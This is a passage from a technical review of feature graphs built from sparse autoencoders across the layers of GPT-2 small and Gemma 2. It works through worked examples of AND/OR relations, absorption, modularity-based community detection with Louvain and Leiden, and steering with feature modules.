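They chose this example because it was easy to interpret, and it may be unusual. Only 1,670 of their 30,720 features had more than one parent. Choosing parents one link at a time also worked badly. On a fixed dictionary, 34.80% of the multi-parent relations found that way still predicted activity on new text, compared with 66.13% when the method chose each set of parents as a whole. Balcells and colleagues' search also builds its groups from separate links.

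### The same gap for OR

A downstream feature is the OR of two upstream features if it fires whenever either of them fires and never fires otherwise. Sufficiencies of 1 establish only the first condition. Suppose that one upstream feature fires on 50 tokens, the other on 40 different tokens, and the downstream feature on 900 tokens that include all 90. Both sufficiencies are 1, but the upstream features together cover only 10% of the tokens on which the downstream feature fires.

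The missing measurement here is the joint necessity, the share of the downstream feature's active tokens on which at least one upstream feature is active. It can't exceed the sum of the two single necessities, here 0.056 + 0.044 = 0.10, so the existing scores can rule out some false ORs, but they can't confirm an OR. If each upstream feature covers half of the downstream tokens, the joint necessity is 1 when the halves don't overlap and 0.5 when they are the same.

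Of the published examples, "Life" is the more plausible logical OR. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Life" with and without a space before it. The label of feature 0/7012 mentions MetLife and Half-Life, which have no space before "Life", so the two upstream features may each detect one of the tokens, and the layer-1 feature may respond to both. The two upstream features for "currently" have almost the same label and could be near-duplicates.

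One additional count, the number of tokens n₁₂ on which the two upstream features fire together, would settle both kinds of group. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of tokens on which each upstream feature fires, and n_d the number for the downstream feature. When both necessities are 1, the joint sufficiency is n_d / n₁₂. When both sufficiencies are 1, the joint necessity is (n₁ + n₂ − n₁₂) / n_d. Scoring pairs in adjacent layers doesn't give n₁₂, because the two upstream features are in the same layer, but counting it for a short list of candidates would take little work.

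### Gates that come from the dictionary

Even when feature activations follow a true AND, the model itself may not compute it. In the first section's example, the state was (3.1, 3.9) and the dictionary had a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 4.5. Suppose the earlier dictionary instead has separate features for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layer between the dictionaries changes nothing. With both upstream features active, the downstream encoder computes 4.98 and the feature fires. With only one active, it computes 1.86 or 3.12 and the feature stays off. The AND comes from the later SAE's threshold, and a threshold of 1.5 would have produced an OR.

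SAE training encourages such features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that sparsity favours composite features when two factors often occur together.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) examined AND gates in the circuit, or network of components, that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. The inputs to a gate almost always came from components with different functions. In Balcells and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the two upstream labels are often near-synonyms, which is what overlapping features would produce. Testing for a gate in the model requires interventions, such as those in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, which removes sets of features to see whether their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

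### Specialisation

Feature 2/24349 responds to "evidence" in court cases, in discussions of what causes economic phenomena, and in connection with scientific data. Two layers later, 4/8314 responds to evidence in court. Similarly, 5/16673 detects "special" in several contexts, while 7/5871 responds mainly to "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official.

Specialisation is identified by high necessity and low sufficiency, as in the earlier worked pair, which scored 0.95 for necessity and 0.38 for sufficiency. The failed AND shows the same pattern with each of its two upstream features, so it is better described as a specialisation of their overlap.

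Features can have this signature without being related in meaning, as in the case of the time-word feature that covered "Republican". Cao and colleagues, who found that case in their work on tree-structured SAEs, propose a further condition. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's state, to find the direction that best separates tokens on which the child is active from all others. Both the parent's and the child's decoder directions must align with the probe's direction. The political feature scored much lower on this condition than the time-word feature's real children. Using the condition between layers would again assume that directions keep their meaning from one layer to the next.

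Balcells and colleagues say they have no theory of how specialisation happens. One explanation is that the model narrows the concept as attention adds context, so a later state can distinguish court evidence from scientific evidence when an earlier one couldn't. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a pattern that fits this. English features at layers 0 and 2 mostly concerned punctuation, function words and parts of words, those at layers 4 and 8 concerned longer phrases, and those at layer 15 included features of discourse and style. But the pattern comes from descriptions of features, so it also depends on what each dictionary learned.

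### Splitting and absorption

The other explanation is that the later dictionary divides the same information more finely. In feature splitting, one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 0, where feature 7112 responds to tokens starting with lowercase "l" and feature 7657 to tokens starting with uppercase "L". Another dictionary for the same layer could have a single feature for both. If the dictionaries for neighbouring layers differed in this way, a feature graph would show features becoming more specific even if the model had computed nothing new between those layers.

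Whether a dictionary learns the general feature or the specific ones depends partly on the sparsity penalty. *HiPACE* (2026) derives the point at which the cheaper option changes:

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of child concepts active at once and α is the size of the part specific to each child. One shared feature adds a penalty of λ and leaves an error of kα², while k separate features add a penalty of kλ and leave no error. The sum of penalty and error is the same for both options at λ = λ_c, and the shared feature has the lower total when λ is above λ_c.

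The two explanations can work together. With k = 2 and λ = 0.6, increasing α from 0.5 to 0.6 raises λ_c from 0.50 to 0.72, so the option with the lower loss switches from one shared feature to two separate ones. A small, gradual change in the model can therefore look like an abrupt change in the graph.

When only one child is active at a time, as with the different contexts of "evidence", the formula has no finite threshold and the specific features always have a lower sparsity penalty. The number of available dictionary entries then limits how many specific features can be learned. According to Peng and colleagues, small SAEs learn one feature for a whole family of concepts, medium ones learn features that each merge the parent with one child, and large ones learn the parent and the children separately.

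The merged features cause what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. (*HiPACE* uses the word for the opposite case, in which a shared parent feature replaces its children.) In a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 3, feature 6510 responds to most tokens that start with "S" but not to "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. The model still represents the first letter of "short", and the decoder direction of 1085 contains some of the "starts with S" direction. Removing 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect disappeared when the team first removed the "starts with S" component from 1085.

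Chanin and colleagues showed why this happens by training an SAE with four entries on simulated data made from four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent), the parent's entry stopped firing whenever the child was active, and the child's entry represented both features' directions. This kept the reconstruction perfect with one fewer active entry.

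Absorption can create a false specialisation or hide a real one. Suppose an upstream feature fires on all 1,000 tokens starting with "S", of which 50 are "short". If the next dictionary absorbs "short", its "S" feature fires on 950 tokens and its "short" feature on 50. The "short" feature then has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.05, just like a specialised feature. If the earlier dictionary absorbs "short" instead, its "S" feature never fires on that word, and the link to a later "short" feature disappears.

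Even occasional absorption breaks a strict rule. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes a typical case in which a feature fires on 95% of the words starting with "S" and fails on an arbitrary 5%. If a downstream feature covered all those words, the first feature's necessity for it would be 0.95, well below a threshold of 0.999.

In a weaker form of absorption, a strong child feature reduces the parent's activation without switching it off. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* found this "soft" absorption in SAEs trained on image data. Balcells and colleagues count a feature as active only above 20% of its maximum activation, so their method could classify soft absorption as the hard form. If a parent's maximum is 20, its cutoff is 4, and a drop from 6 to 3 counts as switching off.

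### Which explanation fits

Hierarchical dictionaries show that general and specific concepts can be present in the same state. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE in which a specific feature can fire only if its general feature does. It represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a direction for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, it learned a feature for marriage with sub-features for divorce, engagement and marriage. Finding a general feature at one layer and a specific one at the next therefore does not by itself show that the model's information changed.

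However, an imposed hierarchy isn't necessarily meaningful. When *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* tested this design on image data, child features were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

The two explanations are easy to separate between layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2, because the layer-0 state contains nothing about the surrounding words. If a layer-1 feature responds to a word only in certain contexts, the model must have added that distinction. A split between uppercase and lowercase needs no context, so it could come from the dictionary alone.

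The "evidence" example is harder to judge because two attention modules have already run before the layer-2 dictionary reads the state. Sparsity gives a weak reason to attribute the change to the model rather than the dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues found more splitting and absorption in SAEs with fewer active features. Bloom's dictionaries have more active features in later layers, so they should split concepts less there. This comparison is rough, since later states may also contain more concepts.

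A linear probe would be a better test. Researchers could collect the layer-2 states on tokens where the general "evidence" feature fires, then train the probe to predict whether 4/8314 will fire at layer 4. If the probe succeeds on new text, layer 2 already distinguished court evidence from other uses of the word, and the layer-2 dictionary had merged them. If it fails but an equivalent probe succeeds on layer-4 states, the model probably added the distinction between those layers, or at least made it easier for a probe to detect.

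## Communities of features

The links described so far join two or three features. Community detection divides the whole graph into groups of features that have more edges to one another than expected by chance. The groups depend heavily on how the algorithm calculates that expected number.

### Modularity

The usual score for a division into communities is modularity. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, describe it as a comparison between the actual number of edges inside each community and the expected number. If L_c counts each edge inside community c once, the formula is

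Q = Σ_c [ L_c / m − γ (K_c / 2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the whole graph, and K_c is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in c, where a node's degree is its number of edges. In a weighted graph, total edge weights replace these counts. The resolution parameter γ is normally 1, and higher values produce more communities.

The second term comes from a null model called the configuration model, which cuts every edge in half and rejoins the halves at random. This preserves each node's degree but not its particular neighbours. The expected number of edges between two nodes with degrees k_i and k_j is then k_i k_j / 2m. This number is larger when both features have many edges, so an actual link between them contributes less.

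Take eight invented features in three layers. The number in each name is the layer:

| Layer | Features for "panic" | Features for "river" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | P3 | R3 |
| 2 | P2a, P2b | R2a, R2b |
| 1 | P1 | R1 |

In each group, the layer-1 feature has an edge to each layer-2 feature, and each of those has an edge to the layer-3 feature. One edge between the groups joins P2b to R3, which makes nine edges in total. P2b and R3 have degree 3 and the others have degree 2, so each group has a total degree of 9.

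Dividing the graph by topic gives Q = 2 × [4/9 − (9/18)²] = 0.39. Putting all eight features in one community gives 0, and giving each feature its own community gives −0.13.

### Louvain and Leiden

Nobody has a fast method that always finds the division with the highest modularity, so researchers use approximate ones. The Louvain algorithm dates from 2008, and Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, count it among the most popular methods of community detection. It has four steps:

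1. Put every node in its own community.
2. Visit the nodes one at a time and move each to the community that raises Q the most, if any does. Continue until no single move helps.
3. Turn each community into one node, and add up the edges between communities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller graph until Q stops rising.

When a node i on its own joins community c, and L_ic is the number of edges between them, Q changes by

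ΔQ = L_ic / m − γ k_i K_c / (2m²)

Suppose Louvain visits P1 first. Joining P2a would add 1/9 − (2 × 2)/162 = 0.086 to Q and joining P2b would add 1/9 − (2 × 3)/162 = 0.074, so P1 joins P2a. If the algorithm continues through the panic features and then the river features in order, taking the first option in a tie, step 2 ends with four pairs: P1 with P2a, P2b with P3, R1 with R2a, and R2b with R3. Q is now 0.19.

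Step 3 turns each of the four pairs into a node. Two edges connect the panic pairs, so merging them raises Q by 2/9 − (4 × 5)/162 = 0.099, and merging the river pairs raises it by the same amount. The stray edge connects P2b's pair to R3's, but merging those two pairs would change Q by 1/9 − (5 × 5)/162 = −0.043. Louvain therefore ends with two communities, one for each topic.

Louvain can produce disconnected communities because it moves nodes one at a time in step 2 and never splits a community after step 3. For example, in a chain of "panic" features, the layer-3 feature may have even stronger links to a group about fear and move there. This disconnects the features below layer 3 from those above it, but moving any one of them to another community may not improve the partition. Louvain then keeps the two halves as one community, although no path within it joins them. In their experiments,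 Traag and colleagues found that up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

The Leiden algorithm is designed to prevent this by adding a refinement phase between steps 2 and 3. Within each community, every node starts alone again and can merge only with well-connected parts of the same community. Leiden chooses randomly among the merges that raise the score, favouring larger gains. The resulting subcommunities become the nodes of the smaller graph, but they start out grouped into the communities from step 2. Two halves of a community that don't belong together are now separate nodes, so they can move into different communities. Leiden also saves time by revisiting only nodes whose neighbourhood has changed.

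Leiden guarantees that every community is connected. It can still group unrelated features, since it optimises the same score.

### Edges that cannot exist

Feature graphs have edges only between adjacent layers, but the configuration model doesn't account for layers. Rejoining the edge halves at random therefore creates many edges within a layer or between nonadjacent layers. In the toy graph, half of the nine expected edges link pairs of features that can't have an edge between them. In a graph of 12 layers with equal total weight between each adjacent pair, the share is 83%.

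A layered null model would rejoin the halves only between the two layers they came from. If a_i is the total weight of feature i's edges to the next layer, b_j is the total weight of feature j's edges to the previous layer, and m_g is the total weight between those two layers, the expected weight between i and j is a_i b_j / m_g, and it is zero for all other pairs. With only two layers, this is the null model of bipartite modularity, and adding up the results for every adjacent pair of layers extends it to a feature graph. Multilayer modularity is less suitable because it is meant for data such as yearly snapshots of one social network, with edges inside each layer and ties between copies of the same node.

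On the toy graph, the layered version gives the two topics a score of 0.40 instead of 0.39. The difference could matter more for short communities within the same few layers, because the layered model concentrates its expected edges there.

Before anyone trained SAEs on language models, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino looked for communities among the units of small neural networks in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017). They argued that conventional methods were unsuitable because those methods assume more edges inside communities than between them, and units in the same layer have no edges to one another. Their method grouped the units in a layer by their connections to the adjacent layers. When they trained one network on three independent problems, the method separated it into three parts.

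Their objection is less serious for feature graphs, where the communities of interest span layers. Most of a "panic" feature's edges can lead to other "panic" features, as in the toy graph. To calculate modularity, Watanabe and colleagues replaced the original edges with counts of the neighbours that two units share. That would be unsuitable here, because two features can share a neighbour only if they are in the same layer or two layers apart. Near-identical features in adjacent layers would never have an edge between them.

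### Small groups in a large graph

The resolution limit causes more trouble than the missing edges. In a large graph, maximising modularity can merge small communities that are clearly separate. If the toy features were part of a larger graph with m edges and had no other links to it, merging the two topics would change Q by 1/m − 81/(2m²). This is positive once m is above 40.5, so the stray edge that was too weak to join the topics in the small graph would then be enough to join them.

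Suppose two concepts each have a chain of 12 near-identical features linked by edges of weight 1, and a single edge of weight 0.1 joins the two chains. Modularity favours merging the chains if the total edge weight in the graph exceeds about 2,400. The feature graph of GPT-2 small is far above this threshold. At least about 20% of features in each layer have a near-identical partner in the next, which alone gives more than 50,000 edges with Pearson correlations of at least 0.95.

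Raising the resolution γ can keep the two chains apart in this case. In a graph with a total weight of 50,000, any γ between about 20 and 800 would do so without cutting either chain in half. A layered null model doesn't help, because it predicts the same total weight between two complete chains as the standard null model.

Another option is the Constant Potts Model (CPM), which Traag and colleagues recommend as free of the resolution limit. Its score is

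H = Σ_c [ L_c − γ n_c (n_c − 1) / 2 ]

where n_c is the number of nodes in the community. The decision to merge two groups no longer depends on the size of the rest of the graph. But CPM also treats every pair of nodes as a possible edge, so a chain of 12 features looks sparse, with 11 edges among 66 pairs. It stays in one piece only if γ is below about 0.028, while the two chains stay apart if γ is above 0.0007. A suitable value exists, but researchers would have to look for it well below the densities that suit ordinary networks.

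### The communities in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues ran both Louvain and Leiden on their graphs of GPT-2 small. The simplest communities they describe are long chains with one near-identical feature per layer, including the "panic" chain. More complex communities have several features in a layer, which respond to related text. Their published examples come from several combinations of measure and algorithm:

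| Shared topic | Edge measure | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The C++ programming language | Jaccard | Louvain |
| An important moment | Jaccard | Leiden |
| "Evidence" in several contexts | Necessity | Leiden |
| "Special" in several contexts | Necessity | Leiden |
| Operations of various kinds | Sufficiency | Leiden |
| The names "allen" and "adams" | Pearson | Louvain |

The C++ community, which has 11 features, is the best published example of a community with a recognisable topic, because a programming language is more specific than a theme such as "operations", which could reflect one word with several meanings.

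For the "evidence", "special" and "important moment" communities, the team also compared the features' decoder directions, which it had not used to form the groups. Within each community, features in the same layer had cosine similarities of at least 0.75, far above the level for random directions. The check doesn't cover links between layers, and the team chose which communities to display.

The last community in the table is a failure, because its 24 features combine two names with no obvious connection. The resolution limit is a plausible cause, since two complete 12-layer chains would have 24 features and one weak edge would be enough to merge them. Alternatively, a broad feature for surnames may correlate with both names. Rerunning the algorithm at a higher resolution would help distinguish these explanations, because two chains joined by a single weak edge should separate.

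The same calculation affects how to interpret the successful examples. Louvain stops only when no merge of two communities would raise the score. In a graph with a total weight of 50,000, a community the size of one 12-feature chain can have an edge of weight 0.1 to another community only if that community's total degree is at least about 450. Small communities must therefore be almost disconnected from all but very large communities. If the resolution was the usual 1, a group like the C++ community may be nearly a separate piece of the graph, which a simple search for connected nodes would also find.

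### Choices that change the division

Balcells and colleagues note that a researcher has to decide whether edges have weights, which score to optimise and where to set the cutoff. They did not publish a comparison of how these choices change the communities found in the same set of features. Simple cases show that the effects can be large.

The cutoff determines whether the graph keeps weak bridges. In the example of two chains joined by a link of 0.1, raising the cutoff to 0.2 removes the link, so no algorithm that requires connected communities can merge the chains. But the higher cutoff also removes real links between a broad concept and its parts.

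If every edge above the cutoff has weight 1, the weak link of 0.1 between the chains counts as much as a link between two copies of the same feature. Merging the chains then raises modularity in any graph with more than about 265 edges. With the original weights, merging raises it only if the total weight is above 2,400.

Whether a community appears at all can depend on the choice of measure. In the earlier example of a feature that splits into 20 equal parts, the cutoff of 0.1 keeps all 20 edges in the necessity graph, so the 21 features form a community, but it removes them all from the Jaccard graph. Necessity also links very common features to unrelated rarer ones, which can merge separate communities.

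Earlier work had the same difficulty. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, reported that the simplified structure they extracted changed greatly with the threshold for connecting communities. In response, they measured each community's effect by replacing its units' outputs with their averages and recording how much the network's output changed.

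Balcells and colleagues suggest an algorithm designed for layered graphs, perhaps with a penalty for placing many features from one layer in the same community. Such a penalty would favour the simple chains over the more interesting communities, in which a concept divides into several features.

### Checks against chance and human judgement

A high modularity score is poor evidence that communities are meaningful. If a graph consists of n separate pieces of equal size, dividing it into those pieces gives Q = 1 − 1/n. A thousand separate chains therefore score 0.999, even if each one links unrelated features. An algorithm that searches many divisions can also find some with high scores in a random graph.

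To test the communities against chance, researchers could randomly rewire the edges between each pair of layers while keeping every feature's number of edges in each direction. Running Leiden on many rewired graphs would show the score and community sizes to expect without any real grouping. Researchers could also repeat the run with new random seeds, and with dictionaries trained from different starting points, to see which communities reappear.

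Human judges need a random sample of communities rather than a selection of good ones. A judge could read the activating text for six features, five from one community and one from outside it, and try to pick out the outsider. This test would be hard to pass for the "allen" and "adams" group, whose members look like two sets. Balcells and colleagues published neither kind of test, so it is unknown how many of their communities resemble the C++ one.

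O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to such an evaluation for groups within a single dictionary. They trained SAEs on embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts and grouped features that were active on the same abstracts. GPT-4o wrote a description of each group and used it to predict which other abstracts would activate the group. The median F1 score ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across six SAEs.

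Their second check was less convincing. Features in the same group were active together 1.8 to 8.4 times as often as features in different groups, but the team had already used joint activity to form the groups. When they weighted joint activity by its strength, the ratio fell to 0.89 for one SAE, so pairs within groups scored lower than pairs across them. The method also began with only the features with the clearest labels. Even so, predicting activity on further text is a much stricter test than reading labels, and it would work equally well for communities that span layers.

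### Modules from a single prompt

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also look for groups of related features, but they build a separate graph for each prompt and test the groups by intervening in the model. They use Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope's 16k residual dictionaries. One of their prompts gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia in three sentences and ends with "The capital city of China is". From each prompt they build a graph as follows:

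1. At each layer, they keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
2. They join two features in adjacent layers if their activations over the tokens of the prompt have a Pearson correlation above 0.9.
3. They remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, then remove any feature left without an edge.
4. They take each connected component as a module. A connected component contains all the features that can reach one another along edges, regardless of direction.

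This procedure has no null model and no score to optimise. A single edge can join two groups, so the eight features of the toy graph would form one module. Separating topics therefore depends entirely on the correlation threshold.

### What a correlation over 32 tokens can show

The prompt about China has about 32 tokens, if each word and full stop counts as one. If two features fire only on the word "China", one at strength 10 and the other at strength 3, the second's activation is 0.3 times the first's on every token, so their correlation is 1. This holds for any two features that fire only on that word, whether they represent the country, its government or porcelain.

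The edge is based on one shared token, whereas Balcells and colleagues treated correlations based on fewer than about ten as potentially spurious. Step 3 makes such edges more common, because a feature that is active on less than 1% of ordinary text will seldom fire on two different words in a prompt this short. If five features at every layer fire only on "China", all 25 pairs between each two adjacent layers get an edge, and the resulting module has 130 features across Gemma's 26 layers.

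A pair of features can also pass the threshold when one of them responds to something more general. Suppose one feature fires at strength 10 on "China" and nowhere else. Another represents whichever country the prompt's question is about, and fires at 10 on "China" and at 2 on each of the three example countries. Their correlation on the 32 tokens is 0.95, so an edge connects them. If the team instead combined the activations from 30 such prompts, covering ten countries with three questions about each, the correlation would fall to about 0.30.

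Deng and colleagues compared prompts and found that the main China modules from the capital and currency prompts were identical. They defined the China module as the features that appear for every question about China. This removes features that depend on the question, but it wouldn't remove a feature for whichever country is being asked about, because that feature fires on "China" in all three prompts. The edge rule would also produce the same module each time if the module's features simply respond to the word "China".

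The graph alone is therefore weak evidence that the features form a unit. Most of the support for the modules comes from the effects of changing them.

### Steering with the modules

The team set each module's features to zero and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Usually only two or three modules had a large effect. For the prompt about China's capital, removing the China module made "Beijing" fall from a probability of 97% to outside the top five answers, which were now all capitals of other countries: Madrid, Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin. Removing the capital-city module instead made "the", "China" and "Beijing" the most likely answers, none above 12%.

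The researchers did the last step of the selection by hand. Labels helped little, since none of the modules from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain. For country facts, they chose the modules whose removal changed the answers most systematically. For the other two tasks, no single module worked well enough, so they combined several.

The tasks each pair a concept with a relation:

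- Country facts: the capital, currency or main language of 10 countries.
- Word translation: 11 English words into Spanish, French or German.
- Verb transformation: the synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter of 8 verbs.

For steering, the team used new prompts without examples. They set the features of the module in the prompt to zero and raised those of a target module to a fixed fraction of their maximum activations. If they replaced China with Nigeria in a question about language, for example, success meant the answer "English". They also changed the relation, and then both at once:

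| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These are the best results from a search over steering strengths, measured on the same prompts. The useful range is narrow, since changing the country succeeded 87% of the time at a strength of 0.05, 96% at 0.10 and 54% at 0.20. The team also extended its lists of acceptable answers after inspecting intermediate results. Success rates would probably be lower on new prompts with the strengths and answer lists fixed in advance, but tuning alone seems unlikely to explain 96% across ten countries.

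The results for verbs suggest a limit on what the relation modules represent. Changing the relation to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked, while changing it to the first letter worked 81% of the time. Deng and colleagues point out that a module for Spanish or for capital cities can promote a particular set of words, but antonyms have no such set. Steering towards their capitalisation module produced phrases such as "The Past Tense Of The Word", so it seems to affect the style of the output. Some verb modules may also represent something simpler than the verb. When the team steered towards "sink" and asked for the past tense, the model wrote "sought" and "slid", which suggests a module for words starting with "s".

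Removing a module mostly left unrelated abilities intact, except when the module was for verbs. Accuracy stayed at 93% or higher on all three tasks without the modules for country facts, but fell to between 63% and 73% without the verb modules, even on questions about countries.

The team repeated the country experiment on the larger Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93%, 97% and 92%. The method worked much less well with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Changing the language of a translation succeeded only 27% of the time, even after the team lowered the correlation threshold to 0.7. They think part of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error.

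### Where the modules sit

Concept modules usually start at the first layer, as they did for 8 of the 10 countries and all the words and verbs. Some concept modules, such as those for China and "love", extend through nearly every layer, while those for Nigeria and "red" are concentrated in the early and middle layers. Most relation modules occupy only the last quarter to half of the model. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete things early and abstract relations later.

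The edge rule could also explain part of this pattern. Features that detect a word like "China" can exist from the first layer because the word is in the prompt. The word "capital" is there too, but the model has to use it at the final "is", where it predicts the answer. Since an edge requires two features to fire on the same tokens, features that detect "capital" early and features that prepare for a city name at "is" would belong to different modules. If the later group has more effect on the answer, the selection will favour it, and the relation will seem to begin late.

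### Modules compared with single features

Deng and colleagues compared each module with the single feature whose removal had the largest effect on the output. For country facts, single features changed the concept in 83% of cases, the relation in 83% and both in 75%, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for whole modules. The team concludes that the model distributes concepts over groups of features. Given that conclusion, it is surprising that a single feature from one layer achieves most of the effect.

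The modules' advantage could also come from repetition. If a China feature has near-identical copies in the next ten layers, removing one leaves the others to respond to whatever information about China remains in the residual stream. Removing the whole chain suppresses the concept at all of those layers. In that case, the module is better because it covers more layers, not because its members represent different aspects of China.

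Two comparisons would separate these possibilities. The first is to steer with a chain of matched copies of the best single feature, one per layer. The second is to ignore the edges and steer with every rare feature among the five most active on "China". If the second set works as well as the module, the features for steering can be selected from the token alone, without the graph.

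## Drawing and reading feature graphs

The communities in the last section were small enough to draw, but the full feature graph of GPT-2 small has 294,912 nodes. Balcells and colleagues compute similarities and communities on the whole graph, then draw small parts of it in an online feature browser. Their choice of nodes and edges can create some shapes in a drawing and hide others.

### From 300,000 nodes to a picture

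The browser can draw either the features active on the final token of one prompt or the members of one community. At the activity levels Bloom reported, a prompt drawing should have between 150 and 650 nodes. Community drawings can be much smaller, and the one for C++ has 11 nodes.

An edge appears only if its score is above a threshold, which is 0.1 in the main example. The team set lower scores to zero beforehand, so a drawing can use a higher threshold but not a lower one. Each row is a layer, with the first layer at the bottom, and each colour is a community. The team assigns no meaning to horizontal position, so two nodes close together in a row aren't necessarily similar.

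### Reading a prompt drawing

The main example joins features by Jaccard similarity and colours them by Leiden community. The pink community on the far left contains features that concern instructions to take an action. A reader can start with a pink node in a low row and follow its edges upwards to see which related features are active in later layers.

The prompt determines the nodes, but the team calculated the edges from 10 million tokens of the Pile. All features active on the final token fire together there, whether or not an edge joins them. An edge means that two features also tend to fire together in the Pile sample. It doesn't show that one influenced the other on this prompt. Attribution graphs, drawn by tools such as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* (2025), try to estimate that influence.

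According to the published caption, the nodes are all the features active for the prompt, not only those on its final token. If the caption is right, some of the nodes may respond to different words and never fire on the same token in this prompt.

The colours also come from the whole graph. Two pink nodes may have no path between them in the drawing because the features that connect them are inactive on this prompt. Leiden guarantees connected communities only in the full graph.

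### Chains, forks, merges and isolated nodes

Four invented features show how much the threshold matters. P is at layer 1, Q and R are at layer 2, and S is at layer 3. The Pearson correlations are 0.96 for P and Q, 0.45 for P and R, 0.60 for Q and S, and 0.30 for R and S.

| Threshold | Edges drawn | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All four | P forks into Q and R, which merge into S |
| 0.4 | P–Q, P–R, Q–S | P forks, but R leads nowhere |
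| 0.5 | P–Q, Q–S | A chain from P to S, with R isolated |
| 0.95 | P–Q | One pair, with R and S isolated |

The choice of nodes can also change the graph's shape. If Q is inactive on the prompt, a threshold of 0.1 gives a chain from P through R to S, although both links are weak.

A chain suggests that features in successive layers respond to much the same text. The evidence is stronger if every link has a high score and no other features would join at a slightly lower threshold. With Pearson correlation, Balcells and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.2 or below before many features had more than ten neighbours. A high threshold therefore makes the graph look as if it consists mostly of chains.

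**Forks.** A fork suggests that a broad feature has narrower successors. In the team's drawing of the "evidence" community, feature 2/24349 is at the bottom and later features respond to the word in different contexts. The team's summary post, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, describes these contexts as mutually exclusive. If they are, the later features never fire on the same token, so a prompt drawing would show only one branch and the fork would look like a chain. If a final-token drawing shows two branches, both are active on that token, so they can't be specialised for mutually exclusive contexts.

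A fork can also appear without any change in the model, because of how the dictionary splits a concept into features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found five features for coffee at layer 18 in a single SAE. If the dictionary for the layer below had one general coffee feature, a low threshold could produce a five-way fork.

**Merges.** A merge suggests that a later feature combines earlier ones or covers the text of both, but near-duplicate features in the earlier dictionary produce the same shape. Whether a merge appears also depends on which features are selected for the drawing. A final-token drawing can show the merge in an AND, because both earlier features are active when the later one fires. It shows a chain for an OR whose inputs are alternatives, such as "Life" with and without a space before it, because only one input is active at a time.

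An isolated node may be a feature with no counterpart in the neighbouring layers. It may also have a close counterpart that fires more than ten times as often, which keeps their Jaccard similarity below 0.1. In a prompt drawing, a node may appear isolated because its neighbours are inactive on that prompt.

Some drawings have no isolated nodes because researchers have removed them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, which draws hierarchies of features in vision models, discards very small components and nodes with very many edges. For an ordinary TopK SAE, the resulting graph covers only about a third of the features. In a feature graph across layers, the same rules would remove short chains and the broad features that connect different topics. The researchers also remove an edge between two features if a longer path already connects them. This wouldn't change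 a graph across layers, because its edges never skip a layer and so can't duplicate a longer path.

### The particle physics flow graph

Laptev and colleagues drew the flow graph for feature 24/res/14548 by finding the feature's nearest neighbours one step at a time. Their published list of 35 nodes contains one residual feature for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers and nine MLP features with similarity scores of at least 0.25.

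| Layers | Topics of the residual features | Topics of the MLP features |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Neglect in families; metaphor and scientific terms; survey data; study results | Quotation marks (layer 0); astronomy (layer 1) |
| 4–6 | Particle physics; mathematical notation; dark matter detection | None |
| 7 | Particle physics measurements | Datasets and classification |
| 8–16 | Particle physics, including W and Z bosons at layer 11 and quarks at layers 12 and 14 | None |
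| 17 | Gauge bosons | Gauge theories |
| 18–19 | Particle physics; scientific measurements | None |
| 20–24 | Particle physics, the Standard Model and fundamental physics | Quantum mechanics; data or performance metrics; gauge symmetries; theoretical physics (layers 23 and 24) |
| 25 | Particle physics measurements and the Standard Model | None |

Reading down from layer 24, the residual features stay close to physics until layer 7. At layers 17 and 7, the MLP match is closer than the residual one. If the residual and MLP directions are roughly perpendicular, the squares of their scores show how much of the new feature's direction each one accounts for:

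Layer 17: 0.48² + 0.79² = 0.23 + 0.62 = 0.85

Layer 7: 0.30² + 0.82² = 0.09 + 0.67 = 0.76

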